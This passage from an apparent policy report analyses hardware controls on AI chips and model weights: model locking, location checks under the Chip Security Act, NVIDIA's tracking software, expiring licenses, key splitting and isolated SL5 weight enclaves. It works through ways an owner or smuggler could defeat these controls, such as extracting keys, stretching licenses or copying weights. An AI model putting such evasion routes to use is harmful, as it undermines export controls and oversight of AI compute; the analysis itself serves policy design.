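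An AdaLoc key for a large model can be too big to fit in a device's secure memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes, so a 5% key would take up about 7 gigabytes. Wang and colleagues put the secure memory available to trusted applications on typical devices at around 10 megabytes. Enclaves in data centers have much more room, but an owner who can rely on such an enclave could put the whole model inside it instead of only the key.

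As with SLIP, someone repairing a frontier model could afford far more retraining than these tests used. Language models are trained on a great deal of public text, so assuming that the attacker has only a small fraction of the training data may be unrealistic.

However, some abilities of a frontier model may be hard to restore by retraining on public text because they come from expensive later stages of training. Refael and colleagues tried and failed to restore Phi-2, which also suggests that repair can be difficult, although their retraining method used little compute. Ahn and colleagues showed that locking Llama 3 8B made it much worse at predicting text, but they did not try to repair it.

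## Location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, is the scheme closest to becoming law. It would require some way of verifying that exported AI chips have not been smuggled to countries such as China, but it would not require a mechanism to stop a chip from working if it were found in the wrong place.

### How signal delay limits distance

Phones can find their position from satellites, but AI chips need another method, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in the answer. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the leading method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It measures how quickly a chip replies to a message and relies on landmark servers,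 which are trusted computers at known locations. With a nonce added to prevent replays, a check works as follows.

1. The landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with a private key that identifies it, and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

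Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

away. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and routers add delays. The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, only 6 are left for travel, and the limit falls to 600 km. But the verifier can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if it is sure the owner can't make the chip sign faster.

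If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur replies to a landmark server in that city within 10 milliseconds, it can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away. Even with a radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300,000 km a second, the chip could be at most 1,500 km from the server. The check is harder in countries that border China. Hanoi is a little over 100 km from the border, so a landmark there would need a reply in little more than one millisecond, and the chip could take longer than that just to sign its reply.

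An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer. Several landmarks can narrow down the location, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

### What a timely reply proves

A timely reply shows that something holding the chip's private key was within range at that moment. A smuggler can't fake this by leaving an ordinary relay near the landmark, because the relay would have to forward the nonce to the chip in China and wait for the signature. But a smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a small device near the landmark, which would answer on time while the chip worked somewhere else. The verifier also has to trust the landmark server, because whoever controls it can report a false time.

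The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the bill, warns that adversaries can easily fool systems in which a chip reports its own location or the verifier infers it from the layout of the network. Delay measurements avoid this weakness because they don't rely on the chip's own report. The center also objects that location methods can be fragile and that nobody has tested them at scale. This objection applies to delay measurements too, since a chip can look farther away than it is when its traffic takes a long route, as happened in Cunningham's tests of split models.

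A location check does not show who is using a chip. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centers in other countries, as The Standard reports, so the chips they use would pass every location check. The US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026. A reply also doesn't show where the chip goes afterward. With weekly checks, an owner could have almost a week to move a chip before missing the next check.

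### What silence means

A smuggler has no reason to let a chip respond to a location check, but lawful chips also fail to respond when they are broken, in storage, switched off or disconnected from the network. A chip at an air-gapped site can't respond to an outside server within milliseconds, as the check requires. A courier can deliver a license to such a site but is too slow to carry the response to a location check.

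Suppose a country has imported 100,000 chips. Smugglers have taken 2,000 of them and keep them offline, and 5% of the other 98,000 miss any given check. The verifier then gets no response from 6,900 chips, of which only 29% are smuggled. If lawfully held chips miss checks independently, only about 12 of them will miss three in a row, so nearly all the chips that miss all three will be smuggled. But if 1% of the lawfully held chips have failed permanently, another 980 will miss every check, and about a third of the chips that repeatedly fail to respond will not have been smuggled.

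When a chip doesn't respond to a location check, somebody has to follow up, usually by asking the owner for an explanation or sending an inspector. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would add the equivalent of ten full-time employees to the Commerce Department, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those employees would also have to write rules, process licenses and report to Congress. Ten people could not investigate thousands of unresponsive chips one by one, although chips at the same site would often share an explanation.

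If a chip stops responding to location checks, this prompts an investigation, but the chip keeps working. Under a license scheme, it would eventually stop. Location checks have no revocation delay to calculate because the verifier has no license to revoke. The verifier can punish the people who sold or moved the chip if it can find them, but Grunewald says that smuggling often involves shell companies, which import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, send them on to China and then disappear. Location checks would not get the chips back, but they could reveal the loss sooner and help officials refuse the next shipment.

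### From a House bill to the defense bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the bill would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on May 15 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). In its July AI Action Plan, the White House also called for the government to explore location verification.

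An August 2025 amendment to the bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the Commerce Department's deadline to one year but still required every covered chip to have a mechanism that permits location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). That version could let the department accept on-site audits or legal statements instead of location trackers.

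The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill that month, calling the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

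The sponsors then tried to attach the Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November 2026 the Senate's version included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support grew that month after reports about NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for suspected chip smuggling.

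On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defense bill. Unnamed sources told the journalist Maggie Eastland that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. She reported that Congress had not yet released the final bill or voted on it.

### What the June 2026 text requires

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who sponsors the Act in the House, published a detailed version in June 2026. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. It could be any of the following:

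- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- a delay check through a trusted landmark server;
- another method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Huizenga's text calls the company statements "attestations", but they are legal declarations, not signed reports from hardware. A chip could therefore satisfy the Act without responding to a signal. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might demand delay checks in a country with a smuggling problem and accept statements from a large American cloud company.

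The main deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law.

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules |
| 1 year | Issue final rules and require a mechanism |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |

The final rules may require companies to report to the government when a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad.

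The Act lists preventing unauthorized use, the purpose of a license, only as a subject for later study. The department would study methods of preventing tampering and unauthorized use, including how they affect performance, whether they might introduce new security flaws and how much it would cost an attacker to defeat them at scale. It could then require stronger mechanisms within two years of an assessment. The last assessment would be due five years after the Act became law, so a new requirement could come as late as seven years after enactment.

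Huizenga's text also specifies that it does not direct the department to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts a device to certain places. It also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. The text does not ban kill switches or geofencing, because it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

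The requirements cover only chips for data centers and don't apply inside the United States. They take effect when a company exports or transfers a chip, so they would not automatically cover chips already installed abroad. The department could also waive them if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions applied.

The final version may differ from the June text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers circulated revised language in November, although Eastland's sources described the last changes as minimal. Eastland says the final measure requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is consistent with the June text.

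### Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips

Foster originally wanted to go further. In 2025, shortly before the House bill appeared, he told Reuters he planned to have regulators write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from booting without a proper license under export controls. The Chip Security Act took up only the tracking. Foster said much of the technology for it was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

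In November 2026 Foster said he would propose a new bill the following year. Infobae reports that it would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting.

The difference matters most after a theft. If a smuggler takes 1,000 chips to China, location checks might show that they are missing, but the smuggler can still use them. Under Foster's plan, the chips would not start without a license. A lawful owner who lost their license would also be unable to start their chips.

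The plan would also depend on when chips check their licenses. If they check only at startup, a chip can keep running until its next restart, which may be months away. A metered license like the one in Petrie's firmware design would stop even a chip that never restarts.

### NVIDIA's tracking software

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips. The rule applies to neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialize in AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software verifies which chips a company has and where they are, for use in Commerce Department audits.

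NVIDIA introduced the software in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance. According to Infobae, the company told Reuters at the time that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), and by the time of the announcement it covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

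TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how Fleet Intelligence works. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program collects data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It works with Hopper chips such as the H100 and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the two newer generations, it also provides cryptographic attestation that the hardware is genuine and its configuration is intact. Without that attestation, the verifier has to put more trust in software that the chip's owner controls.

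It is less clear how the software determines a chip's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses data from the servers and communication delays. TecnoAndroid reports that NVIDIA has not said exactly how locations will be checked during audits or when the requirement begins. If NVIDIA does use delays, the strength of the check will depend on where its landmarks are and whether each reply carries the chip's signature, details that neither outlet gives.

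NVIDIA receives the data first, and customers can use it to prove to Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where they are. NVIDIA therefore verifies its own customers, a role Petrie did not want chipmakers to have.

The program only reads data, and these descriptions mention no way for it to disable a chip. An owner who removed it could presumably no longer pass an audit, but the chip would keep working. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. NVIDIA could refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that didn't comply, but that would matter little to a shell company that planned to disappear after one shipment, and such a company might not count as a neocloud. NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which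 may do more to catch that kind of smuggler.

### The dispute over kill switches

In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over the security of the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), they cited unnamed American experts in claiming that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. They also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. In *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, it argued that they never should, because such a control would be a single point of failure, give hackers a way in and destroy trust in American technology.

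The single-point-of-failure objection is strongest against a switch that one organization controls with one key. Anyone who stole the key could disable chips used by hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. Petrie's shared approvals and separate keys for each batch of chips would make such a theft harder and less damaging.

With expiring licenses, there is also no "off" command for hackers to forge. Hackers could still attack the system that delivers licenses, but each chip would keep running until its allowance ran out, whereas a remote switch could shut chips down at once. Flaws in the license-checking circuits would be harder to deal with, because a manufacturer can't fix them with a software update.

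These safeguards do little to restore trust abroad. A Chinese or Malaysian buyer is unlikely to feel safer because several American regulators have to agree before a chip can run. Publishing the design to show that it contains no secret monitoring would not help much either, since the American government could still openly withhold permission. Sharing the keys among several countries would help more, if the United States were willing to give up sole control.

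The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries. Some buyers might accept location checks in exchange. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law doubts that security and oversight can be combined this way, citing the Clipper Chip, which only one commercial phone ever included.

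NVIDIA's objections are much weaker against location checks alone. A stolen landmark key might let someone falsify a chip's location, but it would not let them shut chips down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says NVIDIA had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The group adds that prototypes already work on H100s, and that chips send out data about their temperature and power use.

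Trade associations replied that the technology needs to be validated globally before the government requires it. The Action Fund objects that this is circular, because nobody can validate it globally without deploying it. Fleet Intelligence addresses this problem, since NVIDIA can now use it to measure false alarms and outages across more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA would learn less about smuggling, because the customers who run the software mostly have nothing to hide.

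Location checks still create a privacy problem because they could give the US government a list of where foreign companies keep their most valuable computers and who uses them. They also may not end suspicions of a kill switch. Chinese regulators made their accusation when no law required even tracking, and a buyer who distrusts NVIDIA's denials has little reason to believe that the company's software only reads data. Publishing the source code helps buyers check the program on the server, but the chip's firmware would have to be inspected separately.

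## How the schemes compare, and what offline use does to them

Unlike the other six schemes, location checks have no way to stop a chip from working. The table compares all seven. Its fifth column gives, for each scheme, a single failure that would defeat it for many chips at once or leak a model permanently.

| Scheme | What the verifier can withhold | Verifier | Controller | Single failure that defeats it | Status |
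|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licenses | A chip's ability to compute | A regulator | The chip's firmware | Theft of the key that signs licenses, or of the key that signs firmware | Design; Intel sold similar licenses for optional features |
| Embedded security blocks | A chip's ability to compute | One or more regulators | Thousands of small circuits in the chip | A flaw that all the blocks share, or theft of the signing keys | Design |
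| FlexHEGs | Permission for restricted workloads | The states that sign the rules | A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | A software flaw in the guarantee processor | Partial prototypes |
| Attested key release | The key to the weights | The developer's key service | A trusted execution environment | One stolen attestation key, or a leak from one machine | On sale |
| Split keys and models | A share of the key, or part of the model | Whoever holds the missing piece | The machine that combines the pieces | For a key, a break-in at the machine that rebuilds it; for a model, a trained replacement for the missing part | Research systems |
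| Locked open models | Useful answers | The model's owner | The downloaded file, sometimes with an enclave | One leaked key or unlocked copy | Tests on small models |
| Location checks | Future sales, but not the use of the chip | The US government or NVIDIA | None | Theft of a landmark server's key | NVIDIA's software covers over 100,000 GPUs; a federal requirement is pending |

Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around controls on or beside the chip until research makes substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews much closer to ready. Those methods also work at a site with no network connection, where most of the schemes in the table are somewhat less effective.

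### From constant contact to none

Some schemes need approval for every use. In split inference, a monitored site can stop the model at the next token, and in the ideal version of OML, the owner can stop it at the next input. The revocation delay is close to zero, but a network failure also stops legitimate users immediately.

A periodic license lets the machine work offline between renewals. *Resourced Authority* separates a slow online process, which signs the licenses, from a fast local one, which counts each use.

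There is little agreement about how often devices should make contact. *ESAU* (2026), a design for checking large groups of small connected devices, notes that earlier research gives no practical standard. Keylime, an existing attestation system, repeats its check every two seconds by default. That is too fast for a large network with communication delays, so ESAU checks every 30 minutes to an hour. The AI proposals allow much longer intervals, with chip licenses that last for days and flexHEG rules that last for a month or more.

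A site without internet access can receive its licenses by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as part of a system for pausing large training runs worldwide. A regulator would normally approve renewals automatically but could refuse them in an emergency, and the refusal would take effect at these sites too.

Delivering licenses by courier slows revocation. Suppose a courier visits a site once a week, collecting requests on one visit and bringing the licenses on the next. If the site has to keep running through one missed visit, each license must last 14 days after it arrives. The verifier may have signed it almost a week before delivery, so the chips could run for up to 21 days after the last signing. An owner could extend this period by waiting to load the license. The chip can prevent that by measuring the license's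 lifetime from when the chip made the request, but the license then has to last 21 days to cover the wait for delivery.

Using a courier also lets the verifier set conditions for renewal. Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring a report of the chip's activity or location. They consider firmware licenses on current chips very unlikely to be secure against a state, but think security cameras might help. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes putting accelerometers in chips so that a chip could shut down or raise an alarm if someone moved it. A site with no network can't take part in a timed location check, so a motion sensor would be a useful substitute there if the owner couldn't disable it.

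A site can also keep a stock of licenses issued in advance. This makes deliveries less urgent, but the verifier can't cancel licenses it has already issued, which is why hoarding was a problem for the firmware design.

The last possibility is to contact the verifier only once. In *Amulet* (2025), a user's device proves its state to the model's provider, receives the decryption key in a trusted execution environment and downloads the encrypted model. The environment then disguises the weights so that an ordinary GPU can do most of the computation. Naskar's design omits even the initial check. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* describes an earlier system of this general kind, MLCapsule, which runs a provider's model in an isolated environment on the user's own machine.

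These designs suit a phone or a factory robot that has to keep working anywhere. They protect the weights from copying as long as no one breaks the hardware's security. But the revocation delay has no upper limit unless the local software also enforces an expiry or a cap on use.

### Why revocation is slower when outages are harmless

A chip can't distinguish a refusal from a broken connection, because in both cases no license arrives. A chip that can run through a ten-day outage can therefore also run for ten days after the verifier refuses to renew its license, however strong the cryptography is.

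As with hoarded firmware licenses, a chip that has m unused licenses in stock, each of length L, can keep running after a refusal for up to

(m + 1) × L.

If the chip renews when half its license remains, it can survive an outage of at least

L/2 + m × L.

With a seven-day license and no stock, the chip survives an outage of 3.5 days and can run for seven days after a refusal.

Renewing more often lets a chip survive longer outages without slowing revocation. If a chip with a seven-day license renews every day, it always has at least six days left, so it survives a six-day outage, and the revocation delay is still seven days. An operator with a good connection should therefore prefer frequent renewals to longer licenses. An isolated site doesn't have that choice, because each renewal needs a courier.

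These formulas assume that a new license replaces the old one. In Petrie's security blocks, a new license adds to the remaining allowance instead. A chip that renews halfway through a seven-day license would have 10.5 days left. If the verifier signed every request immediately, the owner could load one license after another and build up months of allowance. The verifier therefore has to limit how many licenses it signs for each block in a given period, because the nonces only stop the owner from using the same license twice.

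The amount of computing that a refused operator can still do depends on the number of chips. Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity. Together they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸

operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²³ a day. The table assumes renewal at the halfway point.

| License | Outage the site survives | Longest use after a refusal | Operations in that time |
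|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²² |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days, with two more in stock | 75 days | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often use 10²⁵ operations as a limit for a single training run. With a 30-day license, the operator could start such a run after being refused and finish it before the chips stopped. A seven-day license would prevent that but would not stop a run already 90% complete, because the remaining 10²⁴ operations would take only 2.9 days. A one-day license would stop that run too.

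What happens when a license expires also matters. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which unlicensed chips fall to 1% of their performance. At that speed, the 10,000 chips could do about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, as much as in 3.65 days of normal use. This adds about 12% to what a 30-day license permits after a refusal, but it is more than three times what a one-day license permits. A verifier that uses short licenses to stop large training runs would need a lower limit.

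Another way to reduce the harm from outages is to require a license only for some activities. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG could ask for approval only before particular actions, or fall back on its baseline rules when its license expires. A hospital's approved model could then keep running through an outage that stopped new training runs, so the verifier could set a short license for training without putting the hospital at risk. But the chip would have to distinguish between workloads, which a plain license check doesn't require.

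### Counters, clocks and nonces

An offline chip also needs a way to check whether an approval is current. The simplest is a counter, such as the license numbers in the firmware design. It works without a connection, and nothing has to leave the site. The chip can use it to determine which of two licenses is newer, but not how old either is.

A clock could enforce an expiry date, but only if the owner can't control the clock. *Triad* (2023) explains why an enclave can't keep time by counting processor ticks. The operating system can make the ticks appear slower. It can also suspend the enclave for any length of time, and the enclave can't measure how long it was suspended. Triad uses a group of three servers, each of which marks its stored time as unreliable after an interruption. A single isolated machine can't get the time from a trustworthy clock elsewhere.

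A chip that has been switched off can at least keep its clock from moving backward. *HYDRA* (2017), an attestation design for small devices, periodically saves the time to flash memory. After a restart, the device accepts the first request only if its timestamp is later than the saved time, then counts forward from that timestamp. A chip at an isolated site could similarly set its clock from the dates in its signed licenses. However, after six months without power, the chip would still hold the old time and would accept a license that had expired four months earlier. The owner might also roll back the saved time by restoring an old copy of the flash memory. A flexHEG's battery and protected clock would work better, though they add parts that can fail.

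With nonces, a chip doesn't need to know the date, because a license that answers a nonce must be newer than the request. This works as well by courier as over a network, as long as the chip stays on and keeps the nonce in memory. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar rule for attestation, in which the party that sent the nonce uses its own clock to measure how long ago it did so and rejects the result once its permitted lifetime has passed. The two sides' clocks therefore don't have to agree.

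But a nonce prevents replay only if the verifier checks it. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes a flaw in open-source software for checking reports from TPMs, the security chips in many computers. The software verified the report's signature and its record of the machine's state, but never compared the nonce in the report with the one it had sent. When the researchers submitted an old report in a new session, it passed, and the same report failed after they added the comparison.

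Nonces also require communication in both directions, which can be a problem at sites that restrict outgoing data. *Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025) defines an alternative that only requires a site to receive data. A trusted service broadcasts signed "time ticks", and each tick starts a new period for everyone who receives it. A site could receive the ticks through a one-way link or a satellite receiver.

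This works poorly if the chip's owner controls the receiver. If a license lasts for 30 daily ticks, the owner could record them and give the chip one every ten days, stretching the license to 300 days. Birkholz and colleagues warn that numbering the ticks can reveal missing or reordered ones but doesn't prevent delay. The chip could count its own cycles and stop if a day's worth passed without a new tick. That would limit the owner to 30 days of computing, which could still be spread over a year.

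*A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026) describes a system that records how a person writes a document, to help show that they wrote it themselves. The system tries to prove that evidence made during a network failure is fresh. Before the connection fails, the verifier supplies a nonce, which the enclave uses to start a chain of slow calculations. Each step depends on the previous one and on the writer's latest input, so nobody can prepare the chain in advance without predicting what the writer will do.

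The method is less useful for licenses. An AI chip running a fixed program may have no unpredictable human input to add to the chain. More importantly, an expiring license needs proof that no more than a certain amount of time has passed, but the chain can only prove a minimum, because an owner can always pause the machine between steps.

For a connected chip, a nonce combined with a cycle counter is the best of these options, since it prevents an approval from being reused and limits the work each approval permits. Where nothing may leave the site, numbered licenses are more practical. In both cases, the verifier can limit how much the chip computes, but limiting when it computes requires a protected clock.

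### When the power and the network fail together

A long license helps a site keep running through a network failure, but it doesn't help much with a power failure. In Petrie's security blocks, the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. Even if a chip has 29 days left, a one-second power cut stops it from computing until it receives a new license.

A one-second power cut may cause only a brief interruption if the network is working, but without a connection, every chip at the site stays idle until the connection returns or somebody carries the requests out and the approvals back. If the courier trip takes two days, 10,000 chips would lose 480,000 chip-hours, worth $960,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

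Power and network failures are likely to coincide, because a storm or fire can cause both and the site's network equipment needs electricity. If the network were down 1% of the time and the failures were independent, the network would be down during only one power cut in 100. If half of all power cuts also brought down the network, the risk of losing both at once would be 50 times as high. In this situation, a separate route for the licenses, such as a satellite link or a courier, is more useful than a longer license. So are batteries that can keep the security blocks powered while the rest of the chip is off, if the chip's design allows it.

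The verifier may also fall behind when many sites restart at once. Routine renewals for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would require about 230,000 signatures a second. If a regional blackout reset 100,000 of those chips, they would need a billion new signatures. A verifier built only for the routine load would take 72 minutes to produce them, even if it did nothing else. The verifier could give priority to hospitals and other essential users, but it would have to know in advance which chips they use.

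Saving the allowance would prevent most of this, but it would also give an attacker a saved balance to edit, which a chip that always starts at zero doesn't have. O'Gara and colleagues warn that switching a chip off could create an opportunity for tampering.

As a compromise, the variant of the security block that counts licenses with antifuses could change one antifuse for each hour of use instead of one for each daily license. After a restart, the owner would load the same license again, and the block would allow only the hours it had not yet marked as used. A restart would then waste less than an hour. But five years of use would require 43,800 bits in each block, compared with the 2,000 that Petrie allows for daily licenses.

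A chip with firmware licenses can restart using licenses it has stored, so three would cover three power cuts during a network failure. If the power never failed, those three licenses would let the chip run for three extra license periods after it was refused a new one.

### What happens when a machine caches the other party's share

With key splitting, the customer's machine could work offline by saving a copy of the verifier's share, but it would then no longer need to ask the verifier for it. In the earlier example, the machine held 0110 and the verifier held 1101, and neither could find the key, 1011, without the other. Once the machine has saved 1101, it can rebuild the key by itself.

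A key that needs three of five shares is hard to steal while the shares are in five places, because an attacker has to break into three of them. But a machine that has cached three shares has the whole key. If that machine has a 10% chance of being compromised, the key has at least a 10% chance of being stolen, no matter how many other holders there are.

The holders can periodically create new shares of the same key that don't work with the old ones. This protects against a thief who steals one share this month and another next month, but a machine that has already cached enough shares from the same month can still rebuild the key. The verifier would have to change the key itself and encrypt the weights again, and even then the machine could decrypt any old copy of the file.

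Keeping the key on the machine longer also gives an attacker more time to steal it. In Alves and colleagues' system, the enclave erases the rebuilt key after finishing its task. If the task takes one minute, the attacker has one minute, compared with 43,200 minutes if a machine caches the shares for 30 days.

A secure module could hold the cached share and allow only a set number of uses. This would be a reasonable compromise for a site with an unreliable connection, but the guarantee would depend on the module just as a license depends on the chip. The verifier could do nothing if somebody broke into the module.

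A scheme that requires two parties to agree can keep that requirement during an outage only if both are at the site. For example, two employees could each keep a share on a smart card and insert both cards whenever the machine restarted. This protects against one dishonest employee, but much less against their employer, who can pressure both.

### A lapsed license does not bring back the weights

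When a chip's license expires, the chip stops working, but any files the owner has copied are unaffected. At one gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes to copy. An operator who is refused a renewal can do one-thirtieth as much computing under a one-day license as under a 30-day license, but either leaves plenty of time to copy the model.

Using the copy is also much easier than making the original. Two servers with eight 80-gigabyte H100s each have enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model. Petrie's design is meant to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so it would not count as failing if a thief used 16 unlicensed chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips without such controls will keep working long after new ones include them. An expired license on the original machines therefore does little to stop someone from using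 a stolen model.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose model locking, which would address part of the problem. AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and an oversight body would control the decryption key. Researchers could train and test the model on approved chips, but any weights that left those chips would be encrypted. A developer that lost its license would have only encrypted copies.

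This would protect against a leak better than a chip license alone. However, it has to be in place before training begins, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop a developer from misusing a model on its own approved chips. If the oversight body has already released the key, refusing later requests has the same limitation as it does in any other key-release scheme.

### The SL5 standard's isolated enclaves

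So far, a lack of connection has been a difficulty for the scheme, but for a laboratory mainly concerned about theft by a foreign government, isolation is itself the protection. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out preliminary requirements for such a laboratory. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach its highest level of security by 2028 or 2029. They have in mind a hostile operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years to spend.

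The standard would put the laboratory's most sensitive work on a network with no external connections. The weights would stay in even more isolated parts of that network called weight enclaves, which are groups of machines in a single building, unlike the enclaves inside processors described earlier. Only tested and signed software could run there. Weight enclaves could not connect directly to each other over a network, and staff would have to move large files between them on encrypted physical media.

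Two authorized people inside the laboratory would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one would need the highest of the standard's five clearance levels. The laboratory could enforce this by splitting a key between them or using software that requires both approvals. Two cleared people would also have to be present whenever anyone was in the secure area. The chips would still use attestation so that one part of the network could check another before sending it data, but this would not require an outside verifier.

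An online verifier would need a connection that the standard prohibits. An attacker who took over the verifier could use that connection to look for flaws in the software that receives its messages, and an insider could use it to send stolen data out. An attacker could also shut the laboratory down by stealing the verifier's authority or cutting the line, and keeping the systems available is one of the standard's goals. For this adversary, these risks are a good reason to leave the verifier out.

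Isolation can't be complete, because the laboratory needs to get results out of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues propose hardware that limits the rate at which data can leave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. They don't specify a limit. If 10,000 copies of a model each produced 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, sending out all the text would require two megabytes a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in about six days. If only 2% of the text had to leave, the limit could be 40 kilobytes a second, and the same theft would take more than nine months.

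Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output in similar ways, for example by sending out only the model's final answer and not its intermediate reasoning. They acknowledge that the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave. It also makes it difficult to train one model across several sites. One speculative option is to carry updates between the sites once a day, but they say that distributed training may be infeasible under the limit.

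Much of the required hardware doesn't exist yet either. The standard requires AI chips that can block the rest of the server from accessing their memory and resist physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell still relies on the main processor for some of this protection, and that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

The arrangement also lets the laboratory authorize itself. It can stop a thief or an employee acting alone, but it gives an outside regulator no technical way to stop the laboratory. A government that wanted that power could require licenses and send them in by courier. Numbered licenses would suit such a site better than nonces, because nothing would have to leave it. With nonces, the site would have to send out random numbers from thousands of security blocks per chip, which would look exactly like encrypted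 weights. The license files would have to pass through the isolated staging area that the standard requires for all external data, where a small file with a fixed format is much easier to inspect than a live connection.
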